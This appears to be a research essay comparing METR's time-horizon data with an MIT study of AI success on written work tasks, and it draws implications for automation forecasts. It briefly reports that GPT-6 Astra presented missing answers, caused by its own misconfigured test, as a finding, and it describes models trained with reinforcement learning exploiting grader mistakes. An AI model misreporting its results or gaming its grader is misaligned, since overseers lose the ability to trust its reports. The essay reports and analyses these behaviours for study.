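Attempts could also agree for uninteresting reasons, such as a computer fault that affects several attempts on the same day. Zhao compared attempts that METR started together with attempts it started at different times and found no clear difference in agreement, but the test would usually miss a small effect. If the agreement is genuine, it could mean that errors compound as an AI works, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by giving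 an AI the same task at several lengths.

### How mixed difficulty flattens a curve

Repeated attempts show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Mixing hard and easy tasks makes the average success curve flatter than the curve for any one kind of task. An example is a collection in which half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes.

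| Kind of task | 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Easy | 99% | 93% | 50% |
| Average | 75% | 47% | 25% |

For each kind of task, the success curve has a slope of about −3.2 at its own 50% mark, but the slope of the average between 10 and 1,000 minutes is only about −1.1. The AI fails nearly all the hard tasks that last more than an hour or so. Beyond that length, its average success rate declines slowly because only its success rate on the easy tasks can still fall much.

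Averaging across tasks also makes the hazard rate appear to fall even though it is constant within each task, which is Zhao's main objection to the claim that hazard rates fall. Any logistic curve with a slope of −2.3 or flatter could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, so success curves alone can't show that an AI becomes less likely to fail as it works.

METR's tasks do seem to vary widely in difficulty, even at the same length. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss says a sizable proportion of tasks are as hard for AI as typical tasks 22 times as long. METR staff replied that some of this spread comes from poor estimates of how long the tasks take humans. They agreed that both the spread and the poor estimates flatten METR's curves, so the curve for tasks of equal difficulty and exactly known length would be steeper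 than −1.9.

The MIT curve would require a far more extreme mixture. If the difficulty of tasks at each length follows a bell curve, a slope of −0.27 requires a standard deviation of about six powers of ten in human time. About a sixth of ten-minute tasks would then be at least as hard as a typical task lasting 19 years, and human time would be a very poor measure of difficulty. So a mixture can explain why METR's curve is flatter than a constant risk predicts, but it doesn't explain why human time has so little to do with success in the MIT data.

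### Very short tasks and pooled models

The range of task lengths seems to explain little of the difference between METR's results and the MIT study's. METR's collection includes tasks that take a few seconds, which models nearly always pass, and the MIT study has hardly any that short. But when Mertens and colleagues re-estimated METR's slope without the shortest tasks, it moved only from −1.08 to −0.99. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* got a similar result with a simpler straight-line fit, in which success fell by 7.2 percentage points per doubling of human time with the shortest tasks and 7.6 points without them.

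The flat stretch in METR's data between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the MIT curve either, because nine tenths of the task times in the MIT study are half an hour or more. In that range, METR's tasks again get steadily harder as they get longer.

Pooling models seems to explain little of the difference, though it was a more promising candidate. The MIT study combined 41 models, and averaging several steep curves with different horizons produces a flatter one, just as averaging hard and easy tasks does. But when Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model, the curves were, with few exceptions, not systematically steeper than the combined one, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. Allowing for differences between models in a single regression changed the slope only from −0.24 to −0.25.

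But pooling the models may have flattened their METR slope of −1.08. When Zhao fitted METR's strongest models separately, the slopes ranged from about −1.4 to −2.6. The fair comparison is therefore between −0.27 and roughly −1.9, which makes METR's slope about seven times as steep instead of four.

### Errors in the reported times

Errors in task times flatten the MIT curve as they do METR's, but they are a more serious concern in the MIT study because nobody timed the tasks. Instead, each rater read a made-up example and estimated how long it would take a person. In nearly all of the survey, raters made this estimate after reading the AI answers.

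Mertens and colleagues tested this with a simulation. They started with a true slope of −1.08, added random errors to the reported times and measured the slope again. It flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly large.

But the simulation adds errors to the reported times as if they were exact, although they already contain any errors the raters made. The added errors, typically 5.5-fold, also make the times vary far more than they did in the survey. Four fifths of the reported times are between half an hour and 25 hours, a 50-fold range, but the corresponding range in the simulation would be nearly 2,000-fold.

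A better check begins with the spread that the survey actually found. For a roughly straight relationship, random errors shrink the slope as follows:

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true times ÷ variance of reported times)

Both variances are on the log10 scale. If the reported times follow a bell curve on that scale, a 50-fold range for the middle 80% gives a standard deviation of 0.66 and a variance of 0.44. The variance of the true times is this total minus the variance of the errors. To shrink a slope of −1.08 to −0.27, the errors must make up three quarters of the total. That corresponds to a median error of about 2.4-fold, less than half the study's figure.

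| Median error in reported times | Share of the true slope that remains | True slope behind −0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 84% | −0.3 |
| 2-fold | 55% | −0.5 |
| 2.4-fold | 28% | −1.0 |
| 2.6-fold | 14% | −1.9 |

Errors of 2.6-fold in estimating task length would account for the entire gap between the two studies. Errors that large are plausible. METR compared its experts' estimates with the times people actually took, and its results imply a median error of about 2-fold. The MIT raters had less information, since they were judging a short description of a situation they had never been in.

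Errors of 2.4- or 2.6-fold seem implausibly large, because they would leave very little real variation in task length. At 2.4-fold, the middle four fifths of the true times would cover only a 7-fold range, and at 2.6-fold only about a 4-fold range. Yet the average reported time was 1.3 hours in healthcare support and 21.3 hours in architecture and engineering, a 16-fold difference. Individual misjudgments should largely cancel out in averages over a thousand or more ratings, although a few very long tasks can pull an average up. The example tasks, which range from writing three restaurant checks to designing a training program, also seem too varied in length to fit such narrow ranges.

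If the errors are as large as METR's, which is a reasonable guess, the true MIT slope would be about −0.5. Even this correction may be too large, because the formula assumes that reported times scatter at random around the true ones. If raters instead gave a cautious best guess and the true times scattered around it, the errors would flatten the curve much less.

METR's times also contain large errors, but its tasks range from about a second to about 30 hours. If they were spaced evenly over that range, errors of the same size would reduce the slope by only about a tenth. This reduction is larger for models such as Opus 4.6, whose horizons are near the top of the range.

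### What each test asks an AI to do

Mertens and colleagues suspect that the most important difference is in the tasks. METR's are mostly software and research problems with definite answers, while the MIT tasks often have many acceptable answers and draw on a wide range of knowledge. But the MIT slope is also shallow for computer and mathematical occupations, at −0.29 in the July results, so subject matter alone can't explain the difference, and the format of the tasks probably matters more.

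In one of the study's week-long examples, a training specialist at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees must design a nine-month leadership program, with a budget of $150,000, for workers on three shifts at two sites. The answer needs selection criteria, a curriculum, a way to measure results and plans for covering absent workers. A real specialist might spend most of the week interviewing managers, checking union rules and revising the plan after objections. The AI gets every fact it needs in a prompt of about 150 words and replies with a description of no more than 700 words.

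The restaurant checks take a person five minutes, and the AI's answer to them has the same word limit. In the MIT study, a task that takes a person hundreds of times as long may require hardly any more text from the AI. A longer METR task usually requires the AI to write more code, run more commands and deal with more results, any of which can go wrong. If errors compound as LeCun describes, success would fall steeply with task length in METR's test and barely in the MIT study, even if the risk of error in each piece of text were the same.

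Mertens and colleagues discuss the word limit mainly as something that might have made long answers worse. They point out that this would have steepened the curve, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words. Both points are fair, but they don't address the possibility that the format turned long jobs into short ones. The models knew the limit before they began, so they had good reason to outline the work rather than do it in full.

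How steeply success falls with task length also depends on how attempts are scored. A METR scoring program generally fails an attempt if any essential part is wrong, while a worker judges whether an answer is good enough as a whole. If an AI gets each part of a task right 98% of the time, it will get every part right in 92% of attempts at a 4-part task but only 45% of attempts at a 40-part task. If a rater instead accepts answers with up to a tenth of the parts wrong, success on the 4-part task stays at 92%, because even one error is too many, while success on the 40-part task rises to over 99%. The same error rate therefore produces a steep fall in success with task length under one scoring rule and a slight rise under the other.

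Raters may also have graded long tasks more leniently. The blog post *Rising Tides*, drafted with help from several chatbots, suggests that tiredness or charity could have flattened the curve in the study's earlier version. The post offers no data for this, but the concern is reasonable, because an answer to a long task can look usable when its mistakes are just harder to find. Anybody can check a restaurant bill in a few minutes, but the faults in a leadership program might not appear until months after it began.

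The study's stricter standards provide some evidence against this. The slope was −0.26 when only answers of average quality or better counted as successes, and −0.21 when only superior answers did. If raters had just been too lenient with long answers at the minimum standard, a stricter standard should have made the slope somewhat steeper. But it wouldn't have if long answers looked excellent despite hidden mistakes, which only a much more thorough check could find.

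*Rising Tides* also objects that a week is much too long for the leadership program, which would be an error of the kind already considered. It says that people recruited through Prolific probably guessed they were rating AI, and that the researchers told GPT-4 to allow for AI developments expected in the next 12 to 24 months when selecting tasks. The last two could have changed the average success rate, but there is no obvious reason they would have affected long tasks more than short ones.

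METR's design may also make success fall more steeply with task length than it would in ordinary work. Its agents work alone to the end, so an early misreading can ruin everything that follows. By contrast, an employee who gives an AI a day-long job can look at a draft after an hour and correct a misunderstanding. Occasional corrections would presumably help most on long tasks, where an AI has more time to build on a mistake, and so flatten the curve.

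### Which explanations survive

Very short tasks and pooled models explain almost none of the gap. Errors in the raters' time estimates explain more of it than the MIT study suggests, but correcting them would probably steepen the slope only from about −0.3 to −0.5, well short of METR's −1.9. The rest most likely comes from the design of the tests. Longer tasks gave the MIT models little extra work to do, and the raters could accept flawed answers that a scoring program would reject. Neither group has varied the answer length or the scoring rule while keeping the tasks the same, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

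The results from repeated attempts rule out the idea that an AI's risk of failure depends only on the length of a task. They fit better with the idea that tasks contain particular obstacles, which an AI either can or usually can't get past. Dependence between steps still plausibly explains why long software projects are harder than long office documents, but nobody has measured it directly. Until someone does, METR's slope is the better guide for long jobs that an AI carries out alone, and the MIT slope for single documents that a person reads before using.

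## Hard problems solved while routine work still fails

The case for frontier-only progress relies on the contrast between AI's results in mathematics during 2026 and its failures over the same months at work that employees do every week. METR's slope and the MIT slope can't show whether AI is improving faster at one kind of work than at another that takes people just as long.

In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts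 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, also appeared that month and was made with AI.

Six days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on Epoch's own office work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. But these failures support frontier-only progress only if newer models fail at routine work about as often as older ones did.

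### Epoch's test on its own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the test, from October. The tasks span five categories and are jobs that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background it needs and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch grades the result against a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could leave the task to AI. The leading models in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

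Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it. The missing third may also be the harder part. Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work.

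In the November round, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. If Epoch used the same tasks both times, Anthropic's score rose 17 points from one version to the next and OpenAI's didn't change. The Anthropic models would then be a counterexample to frontier-only progress, while the OpenAI models would be an example of it if GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at harder problems. The two November models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so ordinary benchmarks didn't reflect the large difference in how well they do office work.

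The number of tasks passed was zero in both rounds, so it doesn't show any of Anthropic's improvement. Marking only whole answers similarly obscured steady gains in arithmetic. On a task with 20 independent requirements, a model that met each one 65% of the time would pass about once in 5,500 attempts, and at 82% it would still pass only about once in 53.

Epoch also removes tasks from the test once AI can do them. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. This makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it makes the score of zero much less informative about change over time. If an office had 100 routine tasks, and AI could do 60 of them one year and 80 the next, a test that dropped each task once AI mastered it would have 40 tasks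 left in the first year and 20 in the second. AI would score zero both times.

Most benchmarks have a milder form of this problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a test can distinguish between models only when their scores are middling. Designers of new benchmarks therefore have good reason to leave out tasks that models already do dependably, and the benchmarks then don't measure reliability on those easier tasks.

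### Freelance projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In a comment below the post by Hong and colleagues, a reader quotes results from the time of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025. The best agent completed six projects (2.5%) to the required standard, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional quality, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed.

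Models of about the same age did far better on GDPval, where Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time. The success rates differ almost twentyfold, though both tests use professional work. Much of the difference probably comes from what each test counts as the task. A GDPval judge compares one piece of work with another, whereas a freelancer has to deliver a whole project that a client would accept, and one missing or broken file can spoil it. A failure rate on "professional work" therefore depends heavily on how much of the job the test includes. These scores predate all the models of 2026, so they can't show how much freelance work agents can do now.

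### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has measured success on real work at more than one task length and date, so the three patterns can be compared directly. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish, without human intervention, the tasks that its researchers delegate to them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the success rates for two bands of estimated human time. The gains in the other columns are calculated from these rates.

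| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 | 30% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 | 25% |

The two bands gained almost exactly the same number of percentage points, as in a rising tide, but the longer tasks gained slightly more in log-odds, which hints at frontier-only progress. If the middle of each band represents all its tasks, the slope between the two flattened from about −2.3 in March to about −1.5 in October. But a slope drawn through two neighbouring points is sensitive to small changes in either one. If the October figure for the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the slope would be −1.8.

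The average of the March and October slopes is −1.9, the same as METR's. This somewhat supports applying METR's slope to real jobs that an AI does alone, at least in AI research.

The bands are too close together to separate a rising tide from a broad wave, because tasks in the second take only about twice as long as those in the first. Short tasks would be a better test of frontier-only progress. At METR's slope, agents would have succeeded at about 62% of 15-to-30-minute tasks in March. If the log-odds of success had risen as much on those tasks as on the two-to-four-hour ones, the success rate would have reached 83% by October, whereas frontier-only progress would have left it near 62%. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers partial evidence. OpenAI found that success generally rose across several bands of human completion time between January and July,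 which is hard to reconcile with gains only on the longest tasks.

The log-odds of success on the two-to-four-hour tasks also rose at nearly the same pace as on METR's tasks, by about 1.8 a year compared with the 1.9 implied by METR's most recently reported doubling time. But OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on delegated tasks of only a little over two hours, while the reported horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones, which are easier and more verifiable. Naam uses this gap to argue against forecasts based on METR's trend.

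Some of the gap may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR's times are for somebody new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the company's code, METR might give a much longer time for a task that OpenAI puts at three hours.

### Changes in what people delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from March to October may not come entirely from better agents. Such a change could noticeably affect the overall success rate because agents do much better at some kinds of task than others. Between August 1 and October 18, they succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model and delivering its answers to users).

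Suppose that agents never improved at either kind of task, and that researchers delegated nothing else. If monitoring made up 10% of the tasks in March and 50% in October, overall success would rise from 30% to 52%, about as large a gain as OpenAI reported. The example is extreme, but delegation did shift in that direction. In the September edition, OpenAI found that use of agents had grown in every category of research work since January, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs.

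Delegation can also hide progress, because researchers who trust an agent more will give it harder tasks. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level work. If they also chose harder tasks among those that take humans about the same time, the measured success rate for those tasks would fall even as the agents improved. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions that models may have become stronger and that people may have become better at choosing what to delegate. OpenAI could separate these effects by testing an old model and a new one on the same sample of past tasks.

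The scoring also adds uncertainty. In the September edition, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with unclear outcomes, which probably favours work with a definite result. OpenAI has since updated its method. It also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months to July had needed at least one human intervention, so agents were useful on many long tasks that they could not have finished alone.

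AI agents are good at watching a training run for trouble, but they usually fail at writing the software that serves a large model. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), among others, presents this as a sign of AI's strange unevenness. It is quite ordinary compared with the contrast between theorems and office work, because monitoring sounds like the more routine job and serving software takes specialised engineering. A crashing wave or a steep success curve would also produce this gap between monitoring and serving code.

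Anthropic has a comparable measure with a looser definition of success. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The increase could reflect greater willingness to let Claude lead as well as greater ability. Claude also produced some of the ratings.

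### Why quick checks could speed up progress

People usually explain AI's uneven progress by how companies now train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Over very many tasks and attempts, the model gets better at whatever the grader rewards.

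Scoring has to be quick because training takes many attempts. A test program that takes a minute per attempt can score 1,000 attempts in under 17 hours, or in a few minutes if many computers share the work. An expert who takes half an hour per attempt would need 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. If the task is to choose a new direction for research, it may be years before anyone knows the right score.

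The scores also have to be reliable, because training strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score. If the grader mistakes confident writing for correct writing, training will make the model more confident, whether or not its answers improve. More training makes this worse, because the model gets better at exploiting the grader's mistakes.

Whether a computer can check a task's result quickly doesn't depend on how long the task takes a person. Mathematicians may search for a proof for decades, but a computer can check every step once somebody has written it in the formal language of a proof checker such as Lean. A recommendation about which supplier to use might take an hour to write and a year to evaluate. Among tasks of any given length, AI should therefore improve first at **verifiable tasks**, those with results a computer can check quickly, and it may master a long verifiable task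 before a short unverifiable one. On a plot of AI success against human time, this difference would appear as scatter among tasks of the same length.

Difficulty still affects what a model can learn. A common training method compares a batch of attempts at the same task and reinforces what the better ones did. If every attempt gets the same score, there is nothing to compare. With 16 independent attempts scored pass or fail, this happens 85% of the time when the chance of success is either 1% or 99%, and almost never when it is 50%. A model trained this way therefore learns most from tasks it sometimes gets right, and relatively little about eliminating the last few failures on tasks it nearly always gets right. Among verifiable tasks, one would expect gains to spread to harder tasks as models begin to solve them occasionally, while some failures persist on easier ones.

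### Evidence for the explanation

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that progress sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. Epoch suggests that companies haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of setting. But Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), so it could have missed a real acceleration.

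METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar division among AI agents inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security weaknesses and making programs run faster. They were significantly weaker when they had to make strategic judgments, avoid detection or anticipate an adversary.

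The scoring method affects results even within software. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. An automatic test might confirm that a new function returns the right numbers but miss that the code is too confusing to maintain. Human judgment was the stricter standard here, whereas human raters in the MIT study may have been more lenient than a scoring program would have been. Training agents only to pass the test would improve the function's output but do little to improve how they handle the rest of a programmer's job.

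The pace of progress in the two main studies also fits this explanation. Most of the MIT tasks have no automatic check, and their log-odds of success rose by only about 0.41 a year. On METR's tasks, a slope of −1.9 and the 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024 imply a log-odds gain of about 2.3 a year. Disagreement between raters would shrink the MIT figure, so work that is hard to verify is clearly improving, and probably somewhat faster than this comparison suggests.

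None of this shows that verifiability itself caused the faster progress. Epoch AI points out that AI companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics. Programming is also work that their customers pay for and their own staff understand. More training data and attention could have produced faster progress in these fields even if the answers had been harder to check. One of OpenAI's results also fits poorly with verifiability as the explanation. Agents succeed at serving code only a quarter of the time, although automatic tests can check much of what that code has to do, such as returning the same answers as before in less time.

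If verifiability and similar features determine which tasks are hard for AI, they should predict which of METR's tasks a model fails. One analyst tested this and found that they predicted very little. GPT-5.4 went into the computer environment of each of METR's longer tasks and graded the task on about 25 mostly yes-or-no features, including whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether the task resembled common training material and whether it required new ideas. The analyst then compared these features with how much better or worse four strong models had done on each task than their success curves predicted.

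The three features the analyst had named in advance as most promising had small effects, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, only one feature had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. Models did slightly better on tasks they could solve by combining approaches they already knew, and even that result was barely significant on one of the three measures.

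This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it may appear. METR's scoring programs can grade all of these tasks, so the collection contains hardly any of the work on which AI should lag if the explanation is right, and the effect would be hard to see. Errors in the human times would also make a task look unexpectedly easy or hard for reasons unrelated to its features, and the AI grader may have misjudged some features. The result does rule out a simple division of ordinary software tasks into easy and hard ones based on how much effort an agent needs to check them.

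### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks with no scoring program. In one, models had to design new tests of AI abilities. METR's researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Either task may take a person only a few hours, far less than the week-long software tasks that the strongest models can now finish.

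In the same update, however, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably lower than actual usefulness, since METR's staff found no design they would want to use. Still, if progress were frontier-only and left judgment behind, the ratings should have stayed the same. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to judge each result, so there are far fewer results, and the judges' standards may change from one year to the next.

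Studies of scientific research suggest that "judgment" covers several abilities that are improving at different rates. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared AI's ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A design has to answer a given question, and a reader can check it for known flaws, such as a missing comparison group, but it is much harder to establish whether the question was worth asking.

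In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments and drew conclusions from them on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. This may be partly because a machine-learning experiment usually ends in a number that shows whether the idea worked. The result fits the view that AI can acquire judgment through practice when feedback is quick, and that the word "judgment" describes a shortage of feedback as much as a special human ability.

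OpenAI's researchers gave mixed accounts of AI agents in interviews, according to The Rundown AI. They complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop", or large amounts of poor-quality output. They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

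### Solving one problem and getting every invoice right

The contrast between theorems and office work depends on measuring difficulty by what people find hard. Pocket calculators have long multiplied ten-digit numbers, a simple task for a machine that few people can do in their heads. Research mathematics is hard for people partly because it takes years of study to reach the open questions, and Rein has remarked that models look strongest in expertise. Proving a famous theorem may therefore be a much smaller step up from an AI's other abilities than from most people's.

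The two kinds of work also have different standards of success. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, and a proof checker can discard any number of wrong ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 300 attempts will produce at least one about 95% of the time. Suppose the same AI processes invoices and gets each one right 98% of the time. It is 98 times as likely to succeed at an invoice as at a proof attempt, but it will still make about six mistakes in 300 invoices, and someone may have to check all 300 to find them.

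Repeated attempts at the same problem tend to fail together, as METR found for software, so retrying helps less than this calculation implies. But a laboratory can also try many different problems. If it tried 1,000 open problems and solved ten, the public would see ten extraordinary successes, but the success rate would be 1%, which is low even by the standards of METR's hardest tasks. Measuring how reliable AI is at research mathematics would require the full list of problems attempted.

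On October 6, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, along with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. A sign error is much like the missing halving in the MIT study's restaurant bill. Mathematics has unusually good ways of catching such errors before a proof is accepted, so they delay a result more often than they ruin it.

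Comparing older and newer models on routine work alone avoids all these difficulties. The MIT study comes closest to this, and it found no frontier-only pattern. But its newest models came out before the surge in mathematical ability, so its ratings can't show whether performance on routine work has kept pace since then.

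## What each pattern implies for automation forecasts

The MIT ratings end with models from August 2025, so forecasting office work requires extending the trend, which Mertens and colleagues do to 2030. They start from the leading models of the second quarter of 2024, for which their equation gives success rates from 67% on six-minute tasks to 44% on five-day tasks. About 98% of the tasks in the survey fall within that range of lengths. They then add 0.411 to the log-odds of success each year at every task length.

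By 2030, the leading models are projected to give usable answers to most of the tasks 88–97% of the time, depending on task length. The projected range is 85–96% for answers at least as good as an average worker's and 78–91% for superior answers. Near-perfect success at average quality would take until about 2035.

The projection assumes that the pace and slope stay as they were in 2024 and 2025. It also assumes that log-odds keep rising in a straight line when success rates are near 100%, where the study has little data. The researchers repeated the calculation with a different curve, the complementary log-log, and got similar results. They call the projection an upper bound because they expect progress to slow. Developers have increased the computing power behind leading models by several orders of magnitude, and the next increases may cost more than anyone will pay. Improvements in algorithms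 may also be slowing, and chips are approaching physical limits.

These are good reasons to expect a slowdown, but a trend that continues at a constant speed is an "upper bound" only if progress can't speed up. The starting point may also be too low for today's agents, because the models in the study had no tools.

### Years of warning, but few safe tasks

Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to go from doing a group of tasks badly to outperforming the workers who do them within a single year, so workers, firms and governments have several years to prepare. They also conclude that workers can't expect to escape automation by moving to text-based tasks that AI currently does less well, because AI is getting better at those too.

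The study's success rates for different job families suggest that such a move would gain little. Legal work, which has the lowest rate, and repair work, which has the highest, differ by only about 0.8 log-odds. At the pace of progress in the study, AI would be as good at legal writing in two years as it is now at the written part of repair work. Physical work and work that depends on dealing with people may be safer, but the study deliberately left most of it out.

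### How fast a threshold moves

Whether automation looks gradual depends on the measure. A task's success rate takes 4.39/δ years to climb from 10% to 90%. An employer with a fixed reliability threshold instead sees when tasks of each length become good enough to hand over. Each doubling of task length delays that point by one doubling time. A 24-hour task (three working days) is 288 times as long as a five-minute task, or 8.2 doublings, so it reaches the threshold 8.2 doubling times later.

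The table applies both calculations to the MIT figures and to METR's, using the 3.6-month doubling time from the most recent report. METR appears twice because Mertens and colleagues' pooled slope of −1.08 is probably too flat.

| Figures | One task goes from 10% to 90% | A fixed threshold moves from 5-minute to 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MIT study, slope −0.308 | 10.7 years | 22 months |
| METR, slope −1.08 | 4.1 years | 29 months |
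| METR, slope −1.9 | 2.3 years | 29 months |

In a rising tide, AI improves slowly at each task but becomes capable of all of them at around the same time. In the MIT figures, AI takes more than a decade to go from mostly failing at a task to mostly succeeding, while the success threshold moves from five-minute tasks to three-day tasks in under two years. In METR's data, AI improves at each task several times as fast, but the threshold takes longer to move from short tasks to long ones.

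The same equation gives rough dates for office work.

| Reliability threshold | 5-minute tasks | 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | late 2025 | summer 2027 |
| 90% | autumn 2027 | summer 2029 |
| 98% | late 2031 | autumn 2033 |

An office that requires a 90% success rate would therefore hand over its shortest written tasks in autumn 2027 and nearly all the rest by the end of 2029. Anyone tracking success rates would see this coming for years, even though the set of tasks that still needed a person wouldn't change until 2027. Automation could therefore be abrupt even though Mertens and colleagues are right that the improvement is gradual.

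Employers have different thresholds, which spreads the change out. At the MIT pace, AI needs 6.1 years to get from 80% to 98% success on the same task, more than three times as long as a single threshold takes to move across the whole range of task lengths. With METR's steeper slope and faster pace, the same improvement takes 1.3 years, about half as long as a single threshold takes to move from five-minute to 24-hour tasks. So under a tide, work where mistakes do little harm is automated first, whatever its length, while under a wave, short work goes first and the harm from mistakes matters less.

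### When partial success is worth paying for

Some employers don't need a threshold. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write and 15 minutes to check, and the person rewrites it from scratch whenever the AI's version fails. At a 70% success rate, each report takes an average of 33 minutes, with 15 spent checking and 18 rewriting. At 80%, it takes 27 minutes. Each extra percentage point saves 36 seconds, so the firm benefits immediately and steadily from a rising tide, by five or six minutes per report each year at the study's pace. Using AI this way saves time once it succeeds more than 25% of the time.

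But the 15 minutes of checking never go away. To save them, the firm has to stop checking and accept the errors, and then a threshold does matter. If c is the time a check takes, r the time it takes to redo a failed report and D the cost of an error that nobody catches, in the same units, then the firm should stop checking when

failure rate < c/(D − r)

If an uncaught error costs as much as five hours' work, the firm should stop checking the AI's output once its success rate reaches about 94%, but if an error costs as much as a working week, it should wait until the rate reaches 99.4%. Going from 94% to 99.4% would take 5.7 years at the MIT pace and 1.2 years at the METR pace.

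The calculation assumes that checks catch every error and that all errors are equally harmful. Neither is true of a tax return or a hospital discharge letter, where a few mistakes cause most of the harm. Still, it shows why the same model can save a lot of time in a department where average success matters most, but can't be left to work alone in one where even rare failures are unacceptable.

### Forecasts built on time horizons

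The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has forecast automation by asking how long a task AI must be able to do before a company no longer needs human programmers. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that the leading company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. The group originally chose the time horizon it thought such an AI would have, then estimated when models would reach it.

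In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Daniel Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. He moved his expected date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, and a year's work is about 2,000 hours, so roughly 10.7 doublings remained to reach a one-year horizon. At four months each, they would take until autumn 2029. The mid-2028 date therefore presumably relies on doublings getting shorter as AI helps with AI research. Requiring a horizon of three years instead of one adds only about six months, and the 2.3-fold error in METR's task times that ErnestScribbler considered would move the date by about five months.

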